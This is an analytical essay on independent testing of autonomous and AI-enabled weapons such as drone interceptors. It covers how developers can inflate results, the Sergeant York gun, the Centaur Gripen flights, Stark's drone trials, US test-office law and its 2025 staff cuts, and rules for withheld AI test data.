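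Simulation can most safely replace live runs in conditions that lie between those already tested. If the simulator matches live attacks by four and eight drones, testers can reasonably use it for six. An attack by 50 drones would be the most expensive of these to stage live, but it is also riskier to simulate because something new may happen, such as the interceptor's radar confusing one drone with another.

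Testers can check the simulator against live flights by recording its predictions in advance, which Manual 5000.102 also encourages. Before flying 16 real drones, they would record how many the simulator predicts will get through and how much that number should vary. If the live results fall within that range, the simulator becomes somewhat more credible for 30 drones. If it predicts that one drone will get through and five do, the testers have found a fault before relying on the simulator for 50.

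## What goes wrong when developers judge their own systems

A company that tests its own interceptor can raise its score without falsifying anything. Suppose the interceptor stops 28 of 40 attacks, or 70%. The engineers look into the 12 failures, find that range equipment was faulty in four of them, and exclude those runs, which leaves 28 out of 36 (78%). In three of the other failures, a drone crashed just inside the fence and damaged nothing, so the engineers count those attacks as stopped. The score is now 31 out of 36 (86%), and the engineers could defend each decision that raised it.

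### Where a developer's interest can enter

Similar decisions come up throughout a test:

| Decision | An honest reason for it | How it can flatter the interceptor | What an outsider could check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Choosing scenarios and opponents | Engineers start with the conditions they designed for | Drones fly straight, in daylight | Who chose the conditions, and how they compare with the military's own assessment of the enemy |
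| Tuning to known tests | Engineers should fix the failures they see | The software copes with the planned attacks and few others | Whether the score falls when the attack changes slightly |
| Owning the simulator | Nobody else has one as detailed | The simulated camera sees too clearly | The settings, and predictions recorded before live runs |
| Stopping after a good run | Range time is expensive | The test ends on a lucky streak | A dated plan giving the number of runs |
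| Excluding failures | Range equipment does break | Nobody looks for faults in the successful runs | Whether the panel applied the same rules to every run |
| Publishing selectively | Companies have secrets to protect | Only the best results appear | Range bookings and flight logs, which show how many attempts there were |

Tuning a system to its tests is hard to tell apart from good engineering. If a fast decoy beats an interceptor, the engineers ought to fix the fault, but repeating the same attack afterwards mainly shows that the fix worked. Suppose the interceptor then stops 19 of 20 attacks like the ones its engineers practised on, but only 12 of 20 when the decoy comes from another direction. The second score is the better guide to how it would perform in a war.

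A developer can make a mediocre weapon look impressive by stopping its tests after a good result and publishing only that result. Suppose an interceptor's true success rate is 70% and its developer holds demonstrations of ten runs each. Any one demonstration has a 15% chance of at least nine successes. If the developer holds up to five demonstrations and announces the first one that good, the chance rises to 55%. Readers of the announcement would see a score of nine or ten out of ten and could not know about the earlier attempts.

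### Programme offices and armed services

A programme office earns no profit from a weapon, but its staff have usually argued for the weapon's funding, and a bad test result can end the programme. In the Los Angeles Times' *Research, Testing, Production Phases Overlap* (1985), the defence budget analyst Gordon Adams said that nobody had an incentive to examine a weapon closely before production, because the bureaucracy wanted to buy weapons, the services wanted to deploy them and companies wanted to sell them.

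Some of the best evidence on how such interests might affect tests comes from Congress's auditor, GAO. Chelimsky (1988), in *Weapons Testing*, presented its review of operational tests of six major weapons, including the Aquila drone and the Tomahawk cruise missile. The services' own test agencies had reported on the tests, under the oversight of the Pentagon test office. GAO found problems at almost every stage:

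- In four of the six cases the operators were not typical, mostly because testers had picked unusually skilled or experienced "golden crews".
- Some targets were slower, hotter, less manoeuvrable or less well camouflaged than the enemy's would often be.
- Some crews already knew the range or received cues that removed the element of surprise. In one test, somebody got weather data by telephoning the target area.
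- Some analysts removed valid data or lowered the pass mark after collecting the results.
- In four cases, the service's report stated that the weapon had met a requirement when it had not. One report claimed "vast superiority" for a weapon that had done better in only two of five mission areas.

In one of the tests, two of the contractor's data technicians repeatedly got involved despite warnings from officials. At least once, the contractor entered the crew's area uninvited and gave advice during a mission. The Pentagon's inspector general confirmed GAO's allegations that the way the test was conducted broke the law. The interference happened even though staff from the Pentagon test office were monitoring the test on site.

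GAO concluded that the tests tended to make weapons look better than they would in combat. This does not prove that anyone meant to mislead, because easy targets are usually cheaper and safer, and using them could make results too favorable even if the testers had no stake in the outcome. Chelimsky accepts that time, money and safety made some of the limitations unavoidable. Lowering a pass mark after seeing the results is harder to excuse. The review covered only major conventional weapons due for full production by late 1987, so it is weak evidence of how common these problems are now.

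### The Sergeant York gun

The US Army wanted the Sergeant York, also called DIVAD, to protect its forward troops from helicopters and low-flying jets. It had two 40-millimetre guns on a tank chassis, a radar and computer to aim them, and a crew of three. The Army planned to buy 614 for about $4 billion, according to GAO's *Sergeant York* (1986).

To get the gun quickly, the Army took a "hands-off" approach from 1978. Ford Aerospace and General Dynamics built competing prototypes for 29 months, while the Army mainly read the companies' reports and attended quarterly two-day reviews. The Army let the companies drop any of 43 lower-priority requirements to save money, and Ford left out night vision. When the prototypes arrived for a shoot-off in 1980, both were much less finished than the Army had expected.

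The Army chose Ford in May 1981. The contract offered three batches of guns at fixed prices on set dates, whatever the gun had achieved by then. The fixed prices helped to control costs, but GAO found that they also pressured officials to keep buying despite technical problems, because delay would mean losing those prices. In February 1982, GAO's *Tests and Evaluations Still in Progress* warned that nobody could yet reliably assess the gun, but the Army bought the first batch that May.

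#### Tests before 1985

In 1982, after three attempts to show that the prototype was ready for a seven-month reliability and durability test, the Army's testers judged it unfit and stopped. Ford and the Army's project manager then ran a smaller version of the test themselves, according to Senate testimony by a GAO official (Connor, 1984).

Congress received an incomplete account of the gun's tests. The Army had planned to fire 15,000 rounds and drive the gun 4,000 miles to demonstrate its reliability and durability. It fired about 3,600 rounds, and the gun broke down so often that it travelled less than 300 miles. The data sheet sent to Congress accurately noted that there had been fewer events than planned, but it did not mention the breakdowns.

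In 1984, Ford tested a production gun against 26 specifications in its contract and judged that it had met 18 of them. The unresolved specifications included the chance of hitting an aircraft that was not manoeuvring. When Connor testified, the Army's project office had not finished checking Ford's assessment. Caspar Weinberger, the defense secretary, had ordered a more realistic test that summer, but it lasted only five days, and Ford maintained the guns and helped to process the data. The results were inconclusive, and Weinberger paused further production.

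The Army's simulations could not settle the matter either. GAO (1987) examined two that the Army used to study the gun and found little evidence that anyone had compared their results with reality. One covered battles of only 25 to 45 minutes, and most studies using it left out jets. Its early versions represented the gun with data from the ZSU-23, a Soviet anti-aircraft weapon. In the other, helicopters did not dodge and jets flew fixed paths. The two teams of modellers disagreed about how far away the crew could see aircraft, and their compromise still did not represent the gun properly. Nobody outside the Army could have discovered these problems from the simulated scores alone.

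#### Live fire at White Sands

In June 1985, the Army fired the DIVAD gun at remote-controlled F-100 jets and Huey helicopters at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Office Questions Value of DIVAD Gun Tests* (1985), Ford announced that the gun had destroyed six of seven jets and all three helicopters.

Representative Denny Smith, a critic of the gun, replied that an Army videotape showed far more than 18 passes by the targets, with two guns used in each test. If so, the nine kills amounted to fewer than one for every two passes. Counting kills per target instead of per pass can make a gun look much more effective. A gun with only a 20% chance of a kill on each pass has an 83% chance of destroying a target that makes up to eight passes, but an enemy pilot who survived the first pass might already have dropped his bombs.

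John Krings, the first permanent director of the Pentagon test office, called the test's limitations "significant". The jets could not manoeuvre and the helicopters could not hover, so neither behaved like the Soviet aircraft the gun would face. Smith also objected that Ford employees were present, but Krings said they had practically no chance to alter the data. The easy targets were therefore probably a bigger problem than the company's influence on the recorded results.

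#### Four verdicts on the staged battles

From April to June 1985, the Army also staged battles of 30 minutes each to find out whether the gun protected troops better than the older Vulcan gun. It would count as effective if air attacks destroyed 27% to 36% less of the friendly force than they did under the Vulcan's protection. There were 51 valid battles, and four groups assessed them:

| Evaluator | Evidence | Verdict |
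| --- | --- | --- |
| The Army centre that made the first evaluation | The battles and, with more weight, over 1,200 chances to engage aircraft | Ineffective |
| The Army's operational test agency | The battles, except those in which it judged that the aircraft posed no threat | Met the criterion, but broke down too often and took too long to repair |
| A team in the office of the Secretary of the Army | The battles | Significantly better than the Vulcan, with some faults to correct |
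| The Pentagon test office | The same data as the Army | Better than the Vulcan, but did not protect the troops adequately and was too often out of action |

The first group preferred to count chances to engage because 51 battles in varied conditions might be too few for reliable statistics. This gave it a much larger sample, although chances within the same battle were not independent. The operational test agency excluded some battles, which made its small sample even smaller. That may have been reasonable, since a gun can't prevent losses when there is no threat, but readers would need the results with and without those battles to judge.

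GAO said the three Army evaluations became more favourable as they moved up the hierarchy. The Pentagon disputed this, describing the first evaluation as a quick early look and saying that later evaluators had more and better data. It also pointed out that the Army had found the gun ineffective against helicopters hovering beyond its design range.

Better data may explain some of the change in the Army's verdict, but it explains less of the Army's disagreement with the Pentagon test office, which reviewed the same data. The two were partly answering different questions. The Army's test compared the Sergeant York with the Vulcan. If air attacks destroyed 100 vehicles protected by the Vulcan, the Sergeant York could pass by reducing the losses to 73, but a commander who lost 73 vehicles might reasonably say that the gun had not protected them.

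Both sides found the gun unreliable. It was supposed to be available 90% of the time but was available at most 64% of the time. The operational test agency estimated that counting time spent waiting for parts and paperwork would have lowered the figure to 33%.

#### Cancellation

Weinberger cancelled the Sergeant York on 27 August 1985, after the Army had spent $1.8 billion and received 64 or 65 guns. He said that independent tests had shown the gun did not effectively meet the Soviet threat and was not much better than existing weapons, according to the Associated Press' *Pentagon Drops Gun After Seven Years and $1.8 Billion* (1985). Ford replied that the gun had met the Army's contract specifications.

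Ford's reply overstated the results but had some merit. In separate tests that ended in May 1985, the gun met 141 of 163 specifications. Army evaluators considered seven of the 22 misses particularly significant. One was that the system that powered and moved the gun ran for an average of 36 hours between failures instead of the required 260. Even if the gun had met every specification in the contract, it could still have lost to helicopters firing from beyond its range.

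Critics told the Los Angeles Times that the Pentagon could have saved money if it had not resisted the creation of the test office. The office had no permanent director until April 1985, the month the staged battles began. An earlier start might have helped, but an independent office would also have needed enough influence to stop the purchases, which continued even after Army testers rejected the prototype in 1982.

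### The Saab and Helsing flights

A more recent case shows the gap between what a maker announces and what outsiders can check. In May and June 2025, an AI agent called Centaur flew a Gripen E fighter over the Baltic Sea in simulated combat beyond visual range. Saab, the Swedish company that makes the Gripen, worked with Helsing, the German company that developed Centaur. The Swedish defence procurement agency paid for the work.

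Helsing (2025) says the pilot switched Centaur on and gave it full control of the aircraft's manoeuvres, and a safety pilot could take back control at any time. Centaur used data from the Gripen's own sensors and told the pilot when to fire. A human pilot flew another Gripen as the enemy. Saab (2025) reports three flights and calls them successful. The companies say they went from idea to flight in less than six months.

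Accounts of the Centaur flights differ. Shephard Media's *Saab and Helsing hail world-first as Gripen E aircraft flies with ‘Centaur’* reports that the first two flights "were conducted via a simulator" and that only the third was against a crewed Gripen D. It also describes a pilot following Centaur's commands, while Helsing describes Centaur flying the aircraft itself. Perhaps the enemy was simulated in the first two flights and the pilot's role was to fire when told. If so, only one flight tested whether Centaur could use real sensor data against a real opponent.

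The companies' announcements do not give:

- the number of engagements or who won them
- the starting positions and what the human opponent was allowed to do
- how the companies decided whether a simulated missile would have hit
- how often, if ever, the safety pilot took over

No independent assessment appears to be public, although the Swedish agency may have seen fuller results. Marcus Wandt, one of the pilots who flew with Centaur, is also Saab's chief innovation officer. He is well qualified to judge how the aircraft behaved, but he has an interest in the project's success.

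The flights are reasonable evidence that Centaur can control a real fighter and exchange information with the aircraft's systems, since Saab has little to gain from inventing flights that its Swedish customer could check. They are much weaker evidence for Helsing's claim that Centaur has "human-level capabilities" in complex missions. To support that claim, the companies could give Centaur and several pilots the same starting positions and sensor data, then publish every result. Helsing also says that Centaur can gain decades of virtual experience in 24 hours, but that measures only the amount of simulated flying.

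### Stark's drones in Kenya and Germany

Developers have less control over what the public learns when soldiers run the trial and others watch. In October 2025, the German start-up Stark took its Virtus drone to Haraka Storm, a British Army exercise in Kenya. Virtus is a loitering munition, a drone that can circle while it looks for a target, then dives into it and explodes. Stark marketed it as an autonomous strike drone with a range of up to 62 miles, according to DroneXL (2025).

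Stark brought four drones to Kenya and launched two. Resilience Media's *At Haraka Storm, failure is a ‘feature, not a bug’ for Stark* quotes an anonymous source as saying that both missed "considerably". The Financial Times reported that Stark's Virtus drone had also missed in a German trial near Munster, making four failures in four attempts. Resilience Media's source says one drone's battery caught fire in the air, while The Jerusalem Post, citing the Financial Times, says it caught fire on impact. The timing matters because a fire in flight could have caused the miss.

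Another German-made drone, Helsing's HX-2 loitering munition, flew more at the same exercise. *The British Army tests the Helsing HX-2 in Kenya* (Molinelli, 2025) reports 15 launches, all but the first by British soldiers. This suggests that ordinary troops could operate it in difficult conditions, but the launch count does not show how many drones hit their targets.

In its public replies, Stark did not deny the misses. It said it believed in "disciplined experimentation and rapid iteration", according to Militarnyi's *Drone startup Stark clarifies reports on UK and German army trials*. Its managing director, Phil Lockwood, told Resilience Media that companies had to make mistakes on training grounds or they would not be ready to defend anyone.

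Two months later, after December trials at the Altmark training centre, General Carsten Breuer, the head of the German armed forces, said that both Virtus and Helsing's HX-2 had hit their targets more than 90% of the time, according to DroneXL (2026). UNITED24 Media reports that he rejected the earlier claims of poor performance.

Chance is unlikely to explain the change. If Virtus had a 90% chance of hitting and each launch was independent, four straight misses would happen about once in 10,000 sets of four launches. Stark may have fixed a fault that affected all four drones, or the December targets may have been easier, so a success in December doesn't show that the October reports were wrong. Four misses are consistent with a true hit rate of up to 53%, so the October trials didn't show that Virtus was useless.

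The 90% figure is hard to interpret without the number of launches. If it came from 10 hits in 11 launches, for example, the true rate could plausibly be as low as 62%. An outsider would also need to know the software version, the distance, whether the targets moved, whether anyone jammed the drones, and whether soldiers or Stark's staff flew them.

Breuer does not work for Stark, but the German government also had a stake in the result. By early November it already planned to order drones worth about €300 million from each of three companies, including Stark, according to DroneXL's *Germany Awards $950M Drone Contract Despite Disastrous Test Results* (2025). Another failure would have embarrassed it. The Jerusalem Post reports that Stark later won a contract initially worth €269 million that could grow to €2.86 billion.

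According to Resilience Media, before the German armed forces can award a contract for a loitering munition, the company must prove that the system can fly and that its warhead can explode. A drone could do both and still miss its target, so buyers also need trials like those in Kenya.

### What developers' tests are good for

Developers know their systems best. If the interceptor loses a drone at four kilometres, the engineer who wrote the tracking software may recognise the cause in minutes and have a fix ready that evening. An independent evaluator might spend weeks finding the same fault. CNAS notes that errors are cheapest to fix early in development, and it recommends placing operators with the developers at that stage so that the operators can spot problems before the design is settled.

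A developer that never sees failures is probably choosing tests that are too easy. A source in Britain's Ministry of Defence told Resilience Media that it was refreshing to see real range tests instead of claims that were hard to verify. Another source said a large contractor might have had the same failures as Stark inside its own test centre, where nobody would hear about them. Punishing companies for public failures could therefore encourage them to test in private.

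Many of those defending Stark had their own reasons to do so, including competitors and investors who feared that bad publicity would hurt the whole industry. Most spoke anonymously. But Nicholas Nelson, also an investor, said that people should be much less forgiving of poor performance in defence. Ukrainian soldiers may have to choose between a drone that works 80% of the time and a new one that might be better, and if the new drone's maker has exaggerated, those who choose it can die.

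A weapon with early failures can still enter service quickly. The US Army bought the Multiple Launch Rocket System using a strategy similar to the Sergeant York's, with a short competition and early production, and it entered service in just over six years. It also had reliability and accuracy problems, but it was a simpler weapon that did not have to track moving aircraft. GAO notes that the Army had scheduled an operational test of production models before the decision on full production. The developer could work quickly because someone else would check the weapon before the largest orders.

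American law bars makers from taking part in operational tests, according to POGO's *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops*.

By replaying the recorded attack with the old and new software, the interceptor's developer could credibly show that an update fixed a particular fault. The developer could also show that the radar detects a certain type of drone at four kilometres in clear weather, if others are allowed to inspect the raw data. Its reports of failures deserve more trust than its reports of successes, because it has little reason to invent failures.

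The developer's own tests could not establish that the interceptor stops 85% of attacks in war, outperforms a human crew or is safe around friendly aircraft. Testing those claims requires a fair choice of enemies, crews and conditions, and the developer benefits from choosing ones that make the interceptor look good.

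## Who can evaluate independently, and what they need

An evaluator who neither built nor sells the interceptor may still work for people who want it to pass. Anyone who appoints the evaluator, pays for the test or can set aside the verdict has some influence over the result. In the United States, four kinds of organisation evaluate weapons or check other people's evaluations:

| Evaluator | Who appoints its head | Who pays | Who can overrule or ignore it |
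| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A service's test agency | The service's leaders | The service, with the weapon's own budget covering the main operational test | The service's leaders |
| The Pentagon test office | The president, with the Senate's consent | Congress, after a request from the defense secretary | The president can remove the director, and the secretary can buy a weapon despite a bad report |
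| An outside laboratory | Its board or parent institution | Whoever commissions the work | The customer can ignore the findings or end the contract |
| GAO, Congress's auditor | The president, with the Senate's consent, for a 15-year term | Congress | The Pentagon can decline its recommendations |

Service test agencies have the closest contact with the troops who will use the interceptor. They are separate from the programme office, but both answer to the same leaders. This shared leadership may matter most when a result is disputed, as when the Army's verdicts on the Sergeant York gun became more favourable as they moved up the hierarchy.

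Outside laboratories can supply specialists whom a test agency cannot recruit, but their independence depends on their other work. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory evaluated the entries in the AlphaDogfight Trials, and just over two years later it flew its own agent on the X-62A. It would have a conflict of interest if it judged a contest that included its own agent.

Auditors are more independent of the purchase than anyone else, but they mostly examine evidence that others collected. If nobody flew the interceptor in fog, GAO can point that out but cannot run the missing tests. It also cannot make the Pentagon follow its recommendations. According to Senator Elizabeth Warren's office, by 12 August 2026 the Pentagon and the services had addressed none of the 13 recommendations on weapons testing that GAO made in December 2025.

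### The director's powers in American law

Section 139 of Title 10, the part of U.S. law covering the armed forces, defines the job of the director of the Pentagon's test office. PolicyRisk's *Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* reproduces the section as Congress amended it in December 2025. The president must choose a civilian based on fitness for the job, regardless of party. The president can dismiss the director but must give both houses of Congress the reasons.

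The director and staff are independent of the officials responsible for acquisition. The director can raise a concern directly with the defense secretary without anyone's approval, send observers to any operational test in the department, and see any departmental records needed for the job, including the data behind a simulator's validation.

The director can only advise on developmental testing. This keeps the office from having to judge its own work later, but it also leaves the office little control over the early runs in which engineers shape an autonomous weapon's behaviour.

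Section 4171, in the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces*, sets out the order of events for a major programme:

1. The director approves the operational test plan in writing, including its funding.
2. The director decides how many of the weapons the military will buy for the test.
3. The test takes place, and the programme's own budget pays for it.
4. The director reports whether the testing was adequate and whether the weapon is effective and suitable for combat.
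5. Congress receives the same report as the defense secretary, who may add comments.
6. Only then can the Pentagon decide to go beyond low-rate initial production, the limited early batches.

The secretary can approve full production after a bad report but cannot keep the report from Congress. A test run entirely in simulation does not meet the requirement. If the Pentagon starts using the weapon before the production decision, the director must report as soon as practicable.

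An interceptor may be too cheap to count as a major programme. The director can designate it as one, which brings it under the rules on approving plans and reporting results. But the requirement to complete an operational test before full production uses a narrower definition of a major programme, so it may not apply to an interceptor designated this way.

### Contractors in operational tests

Section 4171 bars the maker of a major weapon from having its employees help conduct the weapon's operational test. Company staff who will operate, maintain or support the weapon in combat are excepted, but only for that work.

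This exception could become very wide for software. If company engineers will send updates to the air base during a war, they can reasonably do so during the test. But an engineer who watches the morning's attacks might have a patch ready by the afternoon, and troops would get the same help in war only if the company could keep up that pace for every base. Evaluators should allow the support that the military has planned, with realistic delays, and report results for each software version separately.

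The law also restricts who can advise evaluators. A contractor that helped develop, build or test a system for the military may not have any part in setting the criteria for the system's operational test, unless its only role was testing for the government. The director may hire such a contractor to advise on that system only after determining in writing that the contractor will be impartial. The Pentagon's inspector general reviews each of these determinations.

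### A route around the initial operational test

In December 2025, Congress created an alternative pathway that exempts some programmes from the initial operational test in section 4171. PolicyRisk's *Operational Test and Evaluation of Defense Acquisition Programs* reproduces the provision, section 218 of the annual defence act. The pathway covers programmes that the defense secretary designates and any programme "relating to software and covered hardware" that began on or after the day the act became law. An interceptor programme that started in 2026 might therefore qualify without a designation.

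On this pathway, the service combines developmental and operational testing under one strategy and collects data continuously, including from industry. The Pentagon test office still evaluates the programmes it oversees and can see all the raw data, but it can no longer insist on a particular test plan or approve tests in advance. If the service never flies the interceptor in fog with heavy jamming, the office's director can report the gap but cannot make the service run those tests.

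There is a good argument for continuously testing software that changes every week, because the results of one large test soon apply only to an old version. The government would also own the raw test data, which solves a problem that evaluators often face. The weak point is the developer's own data. The act requires the service to have a process for independently validating this data only "if needed". Even a perfect analysis of such data can give a flattering result if the evaluator did not choose the test conditions.

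The Pentagon had until mid-June 2026 to issue guidance on the pathway. It is unclear whether it met that deadline.

### Data that the developer never sees

For AI-enabled and autonomous weapons, the Department of Defense's Manual 5000.101 of December 2024 adds rules about data. It describes four kinds of dataset, shown here with examples for the interceptor's camera software:

| Dataset | Purpose | Example | Who uses it |
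| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training | Teaching the model | 100,000 labelled pictures of drones and aircraft | The developer |
| Validation | Checking how well the model is learning and adjusting its settings | Other pictures from the same flights | The developer |
| Test | Measuring what the finished model can do | Pictures from later flights at the same range | The developer and the testers |
| Independent test | Measuring performance in realistic and unfamiliar conditions | Transports at dusk, new types of drone, a wet lens | The testers only |

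The independent test set must not share any items with the other three datasets. It has to represent real operations, include new kinds of examples, and allow for false or faulty inputs. Testers can use real or synthetic data.

The shared test set can give too high a score even if nobody trains on it. Suppose a developer tries ten versions of the software on the same 200 pictures and submits the best one. If every version truly identifies 80% of such pictures and the versions' errors are unrelated, the best will score about 84% by luck. On pictures the developer has never used, its score should fall to about 80%.

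Withheld data lose their value as developers learn about them. Showing the engineers a picture that the software got wrong lets them fix the fault, but the picture is then no longer a fair test. The evaluator could move it to the shared set and find a replacement. The manual calls for the independent set to grow over time, which would help. An evaluator who has 40 withheld attacks and uses ten on each update would run out after four updates if the developer learned the details each time.

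The manual's wording is inconsistent on this point. According to one passage, developers and testers should share the test datasets, but according to a later one, test organisations should withhold "the test datasets" for independent testing. The later passage presumably refers to the independent set, but a contract should state this explicitly.

### Access to the model and the trusted agent

Evaluators need to see the training data to make sure their own test data is independent of it. Suppose they have 300 withheld pictures, but 100 are almost identical to pictures the developer used. If the software correctly identifies 99 of those and 80% of the rest, it scores 86% overall. The evaluators could discover that the near-duplicates raised the score only by comparing their pictures with the training set.

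The Department of Defense suggests measuring how similar the test data are to the training data as one way to judge whether a test is adequate. It also wants contracts to give testers access to the model's structure, trained parameters and training settings. The parameters are necessary because training twice on the same data can produce different models, so an evaluator who retrained the interceptor's software from the developer's data might test a different model from the one in the weapon.

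A "trusted agent" helps develop and maintain the test datasets. The test organisation works with the agent to choose data that the developer did not use for training. The programme manager has to set up the agent's role jointly with the test organisations.

Involving the programme manager is practical, because the programme office holds the contract and can get the developer to cooperate. But the programme manager also wants the weapon to succeed. If the agent's pay and next job depend on the programme office, the agent could come under pressure to reveal what the withheld attacks look like. It would be safer for the test agency to employ the agent and keep a record of everyone who opens the files.

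### The gap around reinforcement learning

Manual 5000.101 focuses on supervised learning, in which software learns from labelled examples. It excludes reinforcement learning, generative AI and other advanced types of AI. The manual allows for revisions, so a newer edition may change these exclusions.

The best-known air-combat agents, including both AlphaDogfight finalists and agents that flew on the X-62A, were trained with reinforcement learning. An interceptor could combine a camera system trained on labelled pictures with tactics learned by trial and error. The manual would then cover how the interceptor recognises a transport but might not cover how it decides what to do next.

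The four datasets are hard to apply to such tactics, because an agent creates its own experience by acting in a simulator. Evaluators could still withhold things from the developer:

- attack scripts, including new directions, timings and decoys
- opposing agents and human commanders that the interceptor has never faced
- a second simulator with different errors
- combinations of weather and jamming that the training left out

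The developer also needs realistic opponents for training, so evaluators should supply some and hold back others for testing. Changing only the starting positions of a familiar opponent would be a weak test, since the agent may have learned how that opponent behaves.

### The 2025 cuts to the Pentagon test office

These rules depend on having enough people to apply them. In May 2025, Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon test office to cut its staff and eliminate functions that the law did not require. GAO's audit of June 2026 gives the number of authorised civilian positions in each area:

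| Area | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

The number of civilian positions before the cut is uncertain. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports 126, of which 106 were filled. The two totals probably reflect different ways of counting positions, but both fall to 30 after the order.

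Staffing has recovered unevenly. By January 2026, the space and cyber areas had regained 18 of their original 24 positions. Air and land warfare, the areas most likely to deal with drones and interceptors, had 11 of their original 33. The office also lost a directorate whose work included emerging technologies, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026).

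The office oversaw 173 programmes in the 2025 fiscal year, down from 265 in 2024. The number had stayed between 237 and 266 since 2021. Part of the fall was due to programmes finishing testing, merging or being cancelled, rather than to staff cuts. In other cases, the office decided that oversight was no longer necessary. Even with the shorter list, the office had 3.8 programmes for each authorised civilian position in January 2026, compared with about 3.0 before the cuts. Staff told GAO that they were responsible for more programmes, for programmes outside their expertise, or both.

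The loss of senior posts may also have weakened the office in disputes. Its deputy directors had a civilian rank roughly equivalent to a two-star general, but more junior officials then took on the deputy roles alongside their existing work. Such an official may find it harder to tell a general that the interceptor's test plan is inadequate.

Oversight is particularly limited for the "middle tier of acquisition", a streamlined route for prototypes and weapons that the military wants quickly. In February 2026, the office oversaw 15 of roughly 110 such efforts, although Congress had given it $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to expand this work. Staff worried that the services could use the route to avoid operational tests. Directive 3000.09 would still require an autonomous weapon on that route to be tested, but often nobody outside the service would check how well the service had tested it.

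### The case for the cuts and the case against

Hegseth wrote in his memorandum that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons, and he projected savings of $300 million a year. In November 2025, he made the wider argument for speed: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." Troops who wait for a perfect interceptor have none in the meantime, and people can die because a weapon arrives late as well as because it is faulty.

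GAO found that the reorganisation simplified some processes but reduced the office's capacity for oversight. Senator Jack Reed called the cuts "reckless and damaging". Senator Warren and Representative Norcross complained that the Pentagon had given Congress no analysis to justify them, and asked who had calculated the savings.

The Army spent $1.8 billion on the Sergeant York, which equals six years of the projected savings even without adjusting for inflation. Avoiding one failure of that size could pay for the old office for years, although nobody can know how many failures the office would prevent.

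GAO identified a higher risk that weapons would reach troops with undocumented faults, but it did not identify a weapon that had done so. The lack of a known case is limited reassurance so soon after the cuts, because a fault that testers missed might become known only when the weapon fails in combat.

The critics have the stronger case about how Hegseth made the cuts. Ending contractor support within seven days left little time to find out which work was essential, though some of it may well have been duplicated. The partial return of staff suggests that even the Pentagon found 30 positions too few.

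### What Congress has done since

Congress responded in the defence act of December 2025. The defence secretary must now request enough money for the Pentagon test office to do its legal duties and to fund its contracts with federally backed research centres. According to Counsel Stack's *Director of Operational Test and Evaluation*, the secretary may not reduce seven testing programmes until 30 September 2027. They include one that assesses cyber threats and another on the effectiveness of munitions. The Pentagon can waive the restriction for a programme 30 days after sending Congress a plan.

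Congress gave the office a stronger claim to funding, but the same act created the pathway that takes away the office's power to approve some tests in advance.

It is unclear how well Congress can enforce the new duties. In August 2026, Senator Elizabeth Warren's office said the GAO audit showed that the Pentagon was not meeting the requirements on resources. Congress had separately required a report on the effects of the reorganisation within 60 days, but it had not been submitted by May. War on the Rocks' *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight* argues that Congress has to use funding, oversight and ultimately impeachment when the executive ignores such requirements.

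The test office may change further. The contents list of H.R. 8800, apparently the House's defence bill for 2027, includes a section on the office's deputy directors, according to Bill Sponsor. This may be a response to the loss of senior posts. The House passed its defence bill in July 2026, and negotiations over the final act were still under way in November, as Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform* reports.

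### Britain and France

Britain has no direct counterpart to the Pentagon test office. The Ministry of Defence's main rules on military AI are in JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024). They cover AI systems from planning to use, including testing, and make senior officers in each part of defence responsible for applying the rules. This makes it easier to hold somebody accountable for an unsafe system, but an officer is not an independent evaluator of a weapon that their own organisation wants.

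Britain separates safety regulation more clearly from buying and operating equipment. The Defence Safety Authority is part of the ministry but sits outside the organisations that do either. Part of it dates from reforms after a Nimrod patrol aircraft crashed in Afghanistan in 2006, killing 14 people. A safety regulator can assess whether the interceptor might hit a friendly aircraft, but judging whether it stops enough drones is a separate task. QinetiQ, the company that runs many British test ranges, also sells military technology, so evaluators need to check whether it has a stake in the weapon under test or in a rival.

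France's procurement agency, the DGA, manages weapon purchases and runs its own technical test centres, while the armed forces carry out their own evaluations. The state therefore has engineers and ranges that do not belong to the weapon's maker, but the test centres answer to the same agency that manages the purchase.

An American-style director would add a separate assessment in either country, but would also need permanent technical staff. France's test centres show the value of such staff, which the American office has recently lost.

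### Secrecy, expertise, access and delay

Secret systems can still be evaluated independently, because evaluators can hold security clearances. Secrecy becomes an obstacle when evaluators lack secure rooms or when the programme office alone decides who may see the data. It also makes it hard for outsiders to judge the evaluators. Besides publishing a redacted version of the results, officials could give the full version to legislative staff with clearances.

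The shortage of expertise is harder to solve. Manual 5000.101 requires test teams to include experts in AI, and the interceptor's evaluators would also need people who understand radar, jamming and air defence. GAO found that the Pentagon test office lacked expertise in electronic warfare after the cuts. Without that expertise, evaluators might accept test jamming that is much weaker than an enemy's.

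Many people with the knowledge to evaluate these systems have worked for developers. Excluding all of them would leave evaluators unable to understand the software, but hiring them without restriction would create conflicts of interest. The American rule is sensible because it depends on whether an adviser worked on the particular system and requires an explanation for exceptions. Research centres can help if they do not also build competing agents.

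Depending on the developer for access can undermine even a good test. If evaluators run withheld attacks on the developer's computers, its engineers may be able to see the attacks. Evaluators should instead have a frozen copy of the software on government machines, with the tools to read its logs, and should check that the copy matches the software in the real interceptor. The December 2025 act requires a shared digital environment for testing, which could make this easier, but the contract still has to give evaluators the software.

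Independent testing takes time. For example, 299 clean runs near friendly aircraft take 150 days. Evaluators can shorten this by joining the programme early, before engineers have settled the design or signed away access to the logs. GAO reported in December 2025 that Pentagon policies for most weapons spending largely did not reflect early involvement by evaluators.

American law allows limited production while independent tests continue, which weakens the objection that they cause delay. A base under attack could also receive some interceptors early and use them only against targets an operator has chosen. That mode would still need testing, but evaluators would have more time to find out whether the interceptors can safely choose their own targets.
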